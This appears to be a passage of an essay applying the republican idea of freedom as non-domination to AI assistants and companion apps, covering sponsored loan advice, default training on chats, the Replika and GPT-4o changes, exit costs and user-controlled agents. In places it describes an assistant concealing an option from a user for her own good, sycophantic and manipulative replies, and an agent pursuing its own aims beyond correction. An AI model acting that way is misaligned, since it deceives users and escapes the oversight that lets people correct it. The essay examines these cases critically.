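| The assistant discloses the fee and both costs, and she pays more to get the money tomorrow | Acceptable | Probably acceptable, since she could have waited a week | Acceptable if speed matters to her | Acceptable if disclosure is enough |
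| The assistant hides the 36% loan to protect her | Wrong: she never agreed to let it choose for her | Acceptable: nobody profits | Wrong: unjustified paternalism | Doubtful: it serves her interests but conceals a fact |
| The assistant advises her well, and the provider trains on her chat by default | Wrong unless she knew and could easily refuse | Acceptable for her alone, doubtful for users as a group | Meets both conditions | Doubtful: the provider gains, but she may lose nothing |

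The tests differ most clearly when the sponsored loan happens to be the cheapest. Ruth gets the best loan available, so there is little to object to under a test based on what she lost. But the assistant will recommend the same loan to the next borrower even when it is the worst available, and neither borrower can tell which case they are in. This favours the loyalty test as a basis for regulation. An inspector who found the fee in a contract and the lender's name in the system prompt could act without waiting for borrowers to lose money.

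The loyalty test is less useful for deciding how serious a breach is. A provider has the same conflict of interest whether it takes $60 to recommend the cheapest loan or a ruinous one. Under the capability approach, recommending the ruinous loan is worse, because only that loan could make Ruth lose her home. A regulator could therefore use loyalty to decide whether a provider has broken the rules, and set the penalty according to the damage to borrowers' lives.

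Training by default is the hardest case to judge from Ruth alone, because she loses little and her chat is worth little. The objection is that the provider made the same decision for hundreds of millions of people who had no part in it. An opt-in rule would give each of them a clearer choice, but if one user in five agreed, the model could still learn to recognise the rest.

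## Freedom as non-domination

A provider that trains on chats by default could start asking users for permission, then stop a week later. Users would get better treatment for that week, but the provider would control the decision throughout. One tradition of political philosophy holds that living under such power makes people unfree, even if the provider always treats them well. Its modern supporters call themselves republicans because the tradition goes back to the Roman republic; the name is unrelated to the American party.

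### A kind master and a doorkeeper

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* contrasts freedom as non-domination with two kinds of liberty that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished. People have negative liberty to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, and positive liberty to the extent that they control themselves. Compulsive gamblers have negative liberty because nobody forces them to bet, but they lack positive liberty because they can't stop when they want to. Berlin preferred negative liberty because he feared that rulers would use positive liberty to justify coercing people in the name of what they "really" wanted. The developer of a companion app could similarly justify locking out lonely users by saying it was for their own good.

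Republicans answer with the example of a slave whose master is kind and leaves him alone. On the negative view, this slave is largely free, and he becomes freer as he learns how to keep his master in a good mood. Republicans find that absurd because the master could legally start whipping him tomorrow, so the slave can do as he likes only while the master permits it.

Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, has done more than anyone else to develop the modern version of this view. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* borrows an image from Berlin, who thought that free people need every door open, not only the one they want to use. If that one door were enough, prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. For Pettit, freedom as non-domination also requires that there be no doorkeeper who could shut the doors at will.

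Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies a definition from Pettit's *Freedom as Antipower* (1996) to algorithms. One party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so with impunity and at will.
3. The interference affects choices that the other party is in a position to make.

For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, replacing it with one that carries a penalty, and misrepresenting it through lies or manipulation. An offer that someone can refuse doesn't count, because the old options remain. Accidents don't count either, so a server failure that wipes a chat is not domination.

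People can also authorise interference. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If he refuses to return them sooner, he is following her instructions, so he does not dominate her.

### A companion that changes overnight

Suppose Daniel has talked with an AI companion every evening for two years. He pays $10 a month, and the terms of service let the provider change the product at any time.

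| What the provider changes | What happens to Daniel's choice | What he can do |
|---|---|---|
| The companion's character | He can no longer talk to the companion he knew | Complain or leave |
| Its memory | He can talk to it, but it has forgotten his divorce | Tell it again |
| The price | The same conversations cost $18 a month | Pay or leave |
| The data rules | The same conversations now train the provider's next model | Opt out, if the provider allows it |

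The first condition looks easy to meet, since the provider can make all four changes in an afternoon. One could object that the provider is only changing what it sells, and that a restaurant doesn't interfere with its customers' lives by dropping a dish. The best reply is that Daniel depends on this provider because nobody else sells his companion, whereas diners can eat next door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* describes a similar argument about medicine by the philosopher Tom O'Shea, that sick people can be at the mercy of those who might simply fail to help them.

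The provider's terms let it act at will, but it can act with impunity only in some respects. Italy fined Luka, Replika's provider, for breaking data protection rules, not for changing anyone's companion. Daniel's provider could therefore face serious penalties in Europe for misusing his data, but probably not for making his companion colder towards him.

Daniel also meets the third condition, since he has a phone, a subscription and free evenings. It is less clear how much this choice matters, because Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties such as speech, association and changing jobs, and talking with one particular chatbot is not obviously among them. The case is more serious if Daniel confides only in the chatbot.

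In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from its Replika chatbot without warning. Users could complain, ask for a refund or leave. In March, after weeks of protest, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Some users had become attached to the older model and protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date, and users could save their old conversations but not the model itself.

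Protest worked in both cases, at least for a while and for some users. But *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) explains that in Pettit's theory, people have control only if they influence decisions and also share in setting their direction. Replika and ChatGPT users could embarrass the companies over their decisions, but had no part in making those decisions.

This complaint holds even if the changes were justified. GPT-4o was the model behind OpenAI's flattering update, and some users may be better off without it. Under Pettit's test for governments, people who dislike a decision should be able to attribute it to bad luck rather than to a hostile or indifferent will, because they shared control over how officials made it. A Replika user who lost a partner overnight had no such assurance, even if Luka's reasons were good.

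Providers can also deny people access altogether. Hamilton describes how OpenAI cut off Victor Miller, who had used ChatGPT to build a chatbot that would run for mayor. Few people would want a chatbot as mayor, but a private company decided to cut him off without having to answer to the city's voters.

### When each harm amounts to domination

The danger of monitoring comes from someone else having the record. If Ruth's assistant kept its records only on her phone, in a form that nobody else could read, it could record everything she said without giving anyone power over her. Helder's master's thesis at Leiden University, *Non-domination as a barely fulfillable aspiration under surveillance capitalism* (2026), gives the example of a person who visits an addiction clinic every week. Anyone who knows this could tell the patient's employer or insurer, so the patient depends on the restraint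 of those who know, even if none of them ever tells.

By that reasoning, a neighbour who noticed the visits would dominate the patient too. Pettit accepts that gossip can be a means of domination, including some kinds that the law can't usefully prevent. A provider's power is greater because it can hold years of intimate conversations and search them in seconds.

People may also change their behaviour because of what a company could do. Hamilton imagines a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, in case targeted advertisements spoil the surprise, and compares him to a slave who flatters his master to avoid punishment. The comparison is weak because Hamilton accepts Pettit's requirement that interference be more or less intentional, and no advertiser is trying to ruin the proposal. A better example would be someone who never asks an assistant about panic attacks for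 fear that an insurer will one day use the answer.

Data commodification can occur with or without domination. Suppose a provider buys one month of Ruth's chats for a fixed price, under a contract that bars any other use. The provider has turned her conversations into a commodity but gained no continuing power over her. Suppose instead that it pays her generously every month but can rewrite the terms whenever it likes. The deal may be fair today, but she depends on the provider to keep it fair. Helder's thesis concludes more broadly that exchanging data for services dominates people because they can't negotiate and have few real alternatives. This argument is more convincing for an email account someone needs for work than for a chatbot with a dozen competitors.

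Manipulation has the closest connection to domination, because Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference. In *Manipulation as digital invasion*, a chapter that applies republican ideas to digital nudges, Capasso argues that interference becomes domination when it is uncontrolled or arbitrary. By this test, two nudges that might look identical on the screen can differ in whether they dominate the user. Daniel controls the nagging if he tells his companion to nag him about going to bed by midnight, much as Andrea controls Bob, but not if the provider has the companion nag him to upgrade his subscription.

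A provider that has the power to manipulate people can also dominate them before it uses that power. Even if it has never slanted a reply, it could add a sponsor's name to the system prompt tonight without Ruth knowing.

Helder's thesis takes a narrower view of manipulation. Helder challenges Benn and Lazar's claim that the main wrong is power over whole populations, and argues that online companies dominate individuals too. Helder defines power as arbitrary if it fails to serve the people it affects, if they can't contest it, or if they can't hold anyone to account for it. Helder finds domination in the loss of privacy, in exploitation, and in software that chooses what people read and watch, but not in advertising, because a single advertisement is unlikely to change any one person's mind.

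This is a student's work, and its exception for ordinary advertisements conflicts with its theory. If an unused power can dominate, a low success rate can't make advertising harmless. The rate also isn't always low, since most shoppers who talked with the openly persuasive bookshop chatbot chose a sponsored book. A better reason for the exception is that people can usually recognise and ignore ordinary advertisements, so the advertiser has little control over their choices.

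### Whether a model can dominate anyone

Most republicans think that only agents can dominate, meaning people or organised groups that can act on intentions. Sparks and Jayaram argue from this that automating government decisions could make people freer. A police officer who can choose whom to search has power over everyone on the street, whereas an automated system has no will or mood and applies the same rules to everyone. By analogy, a companion app that applied fixed, published rules might dominate its users less than one whose staff decided each case.

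One objection is that an automated system carries out the will of whoever built it. Sparks and Jayaram accept this for some systems. If a bank's software decides who gets a loan, and customers can neither influence nor contest its rules, the software merely transmits the bankers' interests. They accept automation only if the people it affects have equal influence over it and can challenge its decisions, a standard that commercial assistants rarely meet.

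The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a thought experiment to test whether domination requires an agent. A legislator builds machines to enforce his will against one group, makes them impossible to reprogram, and dies. The group is still at the machines' mercy, but it is hard to name an agent who dominates the group. Some philosophers conclude that a system can dominate people without an agent behind it.

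Assistants differ from these machines because a provider can rewrite a system prompt in a minute or withdraw a model in a day. As long as that is true, the complaint belongs with the firm, and blaming today's models would mostly help the companies that control them. Assistants that plan and act for days at a time make it less obvious that a model could never count as an agent. If one pursued aims of its own and nobody could correct it, it might meet all three of Pettit's conditions.

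Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft University of Technology, divides people into those who shape an AI system, by developing or deploying it, and those whom it affects. The shapers may include more than one firm. Maas traces domination to three sources. First, the shapers make decisions that affect everyone else. Second, the systems are hard to understand, so it can be unclear who should answer for what they do. Third, wider social and economic structures strengthen the shapers and make it harder for others to challenge them.

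Maas developed this account for fields such as healthcare and public administration, but it fits AI companions well. If Daniel's provider rents its model from another company, an update by that company may change his companion without anyone at the provider deciding to change it. The provider can blame the developer, which has no contract with Daniel. Even if an explanation of the model helped him understand the change, he would still have nobody to appeal to.

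### The cost of leaving

One objection to the claim that the provider dominates Daniel is that he can cancel his subscription, and a slave who could leave at any time would hardly be a slave. The political theorist Frank Lovett similarly argues that a person who can easily leave a relationship is not dependent enough for the other party to dominate them. The objection is strong in many cases. Someone who uses an assistant to tidy spreadsheets can switch to a competitor in minutes, so the assistant's provider has little power over them.

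The cost of leaving roughly limits how badly a provider can treat its users before they go. Suppose Daniel expects to use a companion for another two years and would pay $240 to avoid starting again elsewhere. That is $10 a month, so he would be unhappy about an $8 rise in his monthly price, from $10 to $18, but he would stay. If he could take his companion's memory and character with him, moving might cost him only $24, and he would leave if the price rose by more than $1 a month.

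Leaving the provider of an AI companion can be especially hard because it means losing the companion. An employee who resigns from a bad job keeps their skills and perhaps some friends, but Daniel would be giving up what he was trying to protect. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a man who had tried to leave and couldn't.

Memory can have a similar effect on users of ordinary assistants. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect memory to make switching harder, because an assistant that has learned about someone for years will serve them much better than a new one. Leaving also doesn't bring back data that has already been used to train a model or sent to a tracking company.

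Hamilton also replies that data collection is now so widespread that avoiding it would mean almost giving up the internet, even for work. Hamilton adds that people who leave a platform still live under politicians and laws that its remaining users helped to choose. The first reply applies more strongly to Google's email and document storage than to any single chatbot. The second explains why an individual's exit can't solve every problem, but it concerns a platform's power over society rather than over the person who left.

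### Is only the risk of interference important?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that a theory of negative liberty can already explain what is wrong with the slave's position. He can speak his mind, or he can avoid a beating, but he probably can't do both. His master's power makes some combinations of choices unlikely to succeed, which reduces his negative liberty. On this view, talk of domination is just a more obscure way of describing how secure people are from interference.

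Suppose two companion apps each have a 1% chance of altering a user's companion against their wishes in a given year. The risk is low in the first app because its founder adores her customers, and in the second because the contract forbids such changes without consent and an outside body can order the company to reverse them. If freedom depends only on this risk, users of the two apps are equally free.

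Pettit replies that a kind master is only one way to make interference unlikely, and that republicans want to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character. Users of the second app can demand that it keep the companion as it is, while users of the first can only hope that it will. Carter and Kramer could answer that this difference matters only if it affects what eventually happens. Founders sell companies and investors lose patience, so the first app's true risk over ten years may be much more than 1% a year.

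That answer is reasonable, but users and regulators would then have to predict what a company's future owners will want, which is difficult. Anyone can read a contract today and see what it forbids. So even someone who cares only about risk has a practical reason to look at who has the power.

The objection also shows a limit of the republican view. If the contract were so badly enforced that the second app had a 30% chance of changing people's companions, many users would sensibly choose the devoted founder's app. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some republicans accept this and value freedom from interference separately, though they disagree about how much weight to give it.

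### Whether every powerful service dominates

If the mere capacity to interfere counts as domination, domination seems to be everywhere. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman points out that strong people could overpower weak ones, persuasive people could talk the gullible out of their savings, and carers could hurt those they look after. By this standard, hospitals, banks and search engines would all dominate their users. Hamilton does little to dispute this, and agrees that republicans could make similar criticisms of television and newspapers.

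A better reply is to ask what an organisation can do without penalty. Almost anyone is physically able to hurt a neighbour, but the law makes it risky. A surgeon has far more power over a patient than a companion app has over Daniel, but can't use it at will because patients can usually see their records, complain to a regulator and sue. On this reading, the problem is a lack of control over power, not power or usefulness itself.

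The three conditions still cover many trivial cases. The maker of a calculator app technically meets them all because it can rearrange the buttons without asking anyone. Pettit deals with this partly by concentrating on basic liberties and treating domination as a matter of degree. Any rule based on the account would therefore have to specify which services matter. It could reasonably start with assistants that store intimate conversations, act on people's accounts, or serve as someone's main confidant.

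Republicans also disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Lovett thinks that reliable, well-known rules are enough to stop it from being arbitrary, even if the people under them had no part in writing them. Many other republicans think that those people must share control. Suppose a provider announces that it will change every companion's character on 1 January each year, and always does so. Lovett could call its power less arbitrary, since Daniel would know when to expect the change. The other republicans would still call it arbitrary, because Daniel would have no say in how his companion changed.

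### Judging a provider before anything goes wrong

The account mainly gives users a complaint they can make before a provider has misused its power. Tests for manipulation require a manipulative reply, and claims of exploitation require an unfair bargain. Duties of loyalty can apply earlier, once a conflict of interest arises. Even if Daniel's provider is honest, generous and free of advertising, he can still object that nothing prevents it from changing.

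The account's weakness is that there is no agreed way to measure domination. Pettit lists five ways in which it can vary, including how easily the powerful party could interfere, how lasting its power is, and which kinds of interference are open to it, but the account doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other. One provider might give 90 days' notice of every change but let users take nothing with them when they leave, while another might let them take everything but change its product without notice. Republicans can't calculate which provider dominates its users more.

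Pettit avoids the need for a total by asking whether people have enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Daniel could apply an equivalent test to the provider by asking whether he would feel safe criticising it in public, refusing its new data rules or missing a payment, or whether he would worry about what might happen to his companion.

Researchers could also record signs that don't depend on anyone's feelings.

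| Sign | What to record |
|---|---|
| Exit costs | How long it takes to set up an equally useful assistant elsewhere, and how much of its memory the user can take |
| Notice | How many days pass between an announcement and the change |
| Appeal | Whether someone outside the company decides, and how often users win |
| Fixed terms | Which rules the provider can't change without consent |
| Inspection | Whether outsiders can check system prompts, training rewards and data use |

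Some of this information already exists. OpenAI retired GPT-4o with no notice in August 2025 and with about 15 days' notice in February 2026. The memory test by Jarin and colleagues suggests that a user who copied ChatGPT's visible memory list to another assistant would move only about half of what ChatGPT could recall.

These signs would also need testing, because a company could score well by giving long notice of trivial changes or setting up an appeals body that always agreed with it. Researchers could check whether users of higher-scoring providers face fewer unwelcome changes and speak more freely.

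### Making providers answer to users

Pettit suggests three ways to reduce domination: protect weaker parties against the stronger, regulate what the stronger can do, and give the weaker new powers. Companies have supplied some of these powers themselves. Hamilton mentions the "Not Interested" button on social media and Apple's option to ask apps not to track people. Such controls are useful, but their makers can usually remove them, so republican theorists doubt that self-regulation is enough.

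Accountability means a provider has to give reasons and face consequences. Hamilton wants companies to explain their recommendations and make them easier to override. Companies operate across borders, so Hamilton also calls for international institutions, modelled on the EU, that can settle disputes. Such institutions would be slow to create, and they would need power over companies while remaining accountable themselves.

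Users also need some way to contest a decision. Republican writers on government ask for public reasons, equal access, and an impartial forum for objections. For an assistant, this might mean publishing the reason for a major change, letting both free users and subscribers appeal, and having an independent body decide the appeals. Helder's thesis describes a man who lost his Google account. The company said he had broken its terms but did not tell him exactly how, so he had no specific charge to contest.

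Such rights could conflict with safety. When an update made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT's users, OpenAI began withdrawing it within days, but a strict 90-day notice rule would have left users with it for months. A rule could allow emergency changes if the provider published its reasons and an outside body reviewed them afterwards. Republicans can accept this because they allow officials some discretion as long as those officials have to answer for how they use it.

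Kapoor and colleagues want governments to apply existing data portability rules to AI agents from the outset, so that people can switch agents whenever they wish. The text of old chats is fairly easy to move, but a companion's character is harder because much of it comes from a model that a company owns. Exported memories may also contain secrets about the user's friends, which a second company would then hold.

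### Assistants that work only for the user

Kapoor and colleagues propose a more radical remedy, which is to remove the agent from the platform's control. They distinguish platform agents from agent advocates. A platform agent serves the business interests of a company that stands between users and the things they want. An agent advocate represents only the user, as a lawyer represents a client. It could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could see and control what it did.

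An advocate could search several shops for Ruth without showing her their advertisements, block attempts to track her, and compare loans without taking a fee from anyone. It could also combine her feeds from different social networks, so that she would lose less by leaving one. If the shops and lenders had agents too, the two sides could deal directly, without a platform setting the terms for both.

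This would require capable models that no platform controls, affordable computing power, and rules that stop large companies from blocking other people's agents. Agents would also need common communication protocols and credentials showing who is responsible for them. Kapoor and colleagues suggest independent clearing houses to detect fraud and collusion between agents. They argue that these would not become new platforms, because each would do only one job. But a clearing house that every transaction had to pass through would be a gatekeeper and would need similar checks.

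In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues considered the objection that agents might never be reliable enough for wide use. OpenAI now sells agents that keep working after the user closes the app, which makes that objection much weaker. It also strengthens their prediction that platforms would offer such agents first. Large companies already have the users, the data and the computers, and many people will prefer the convenience of a product they know.

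Nobody has found a way to guarantee that a model will be loyal to its user. An advocate could misinterpret its instructions, and a criminal could use one for fraud. The company that built the advocate might also change its priorities once it had enough customers. Open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves, offer some protection against this because the developer can't alter or recall a downloaded copy. With one, Daniel could keep the same companion as long as he had a machine that could run it.

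Daniel might not get a better companion, though. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the open-weight DeepSeek and Qwen models failed far more of the checks for flattery and similar behaviour than Grok-4.7 did. He could replace his model or change its instructions, but he would first have to notice that it was flattering him.
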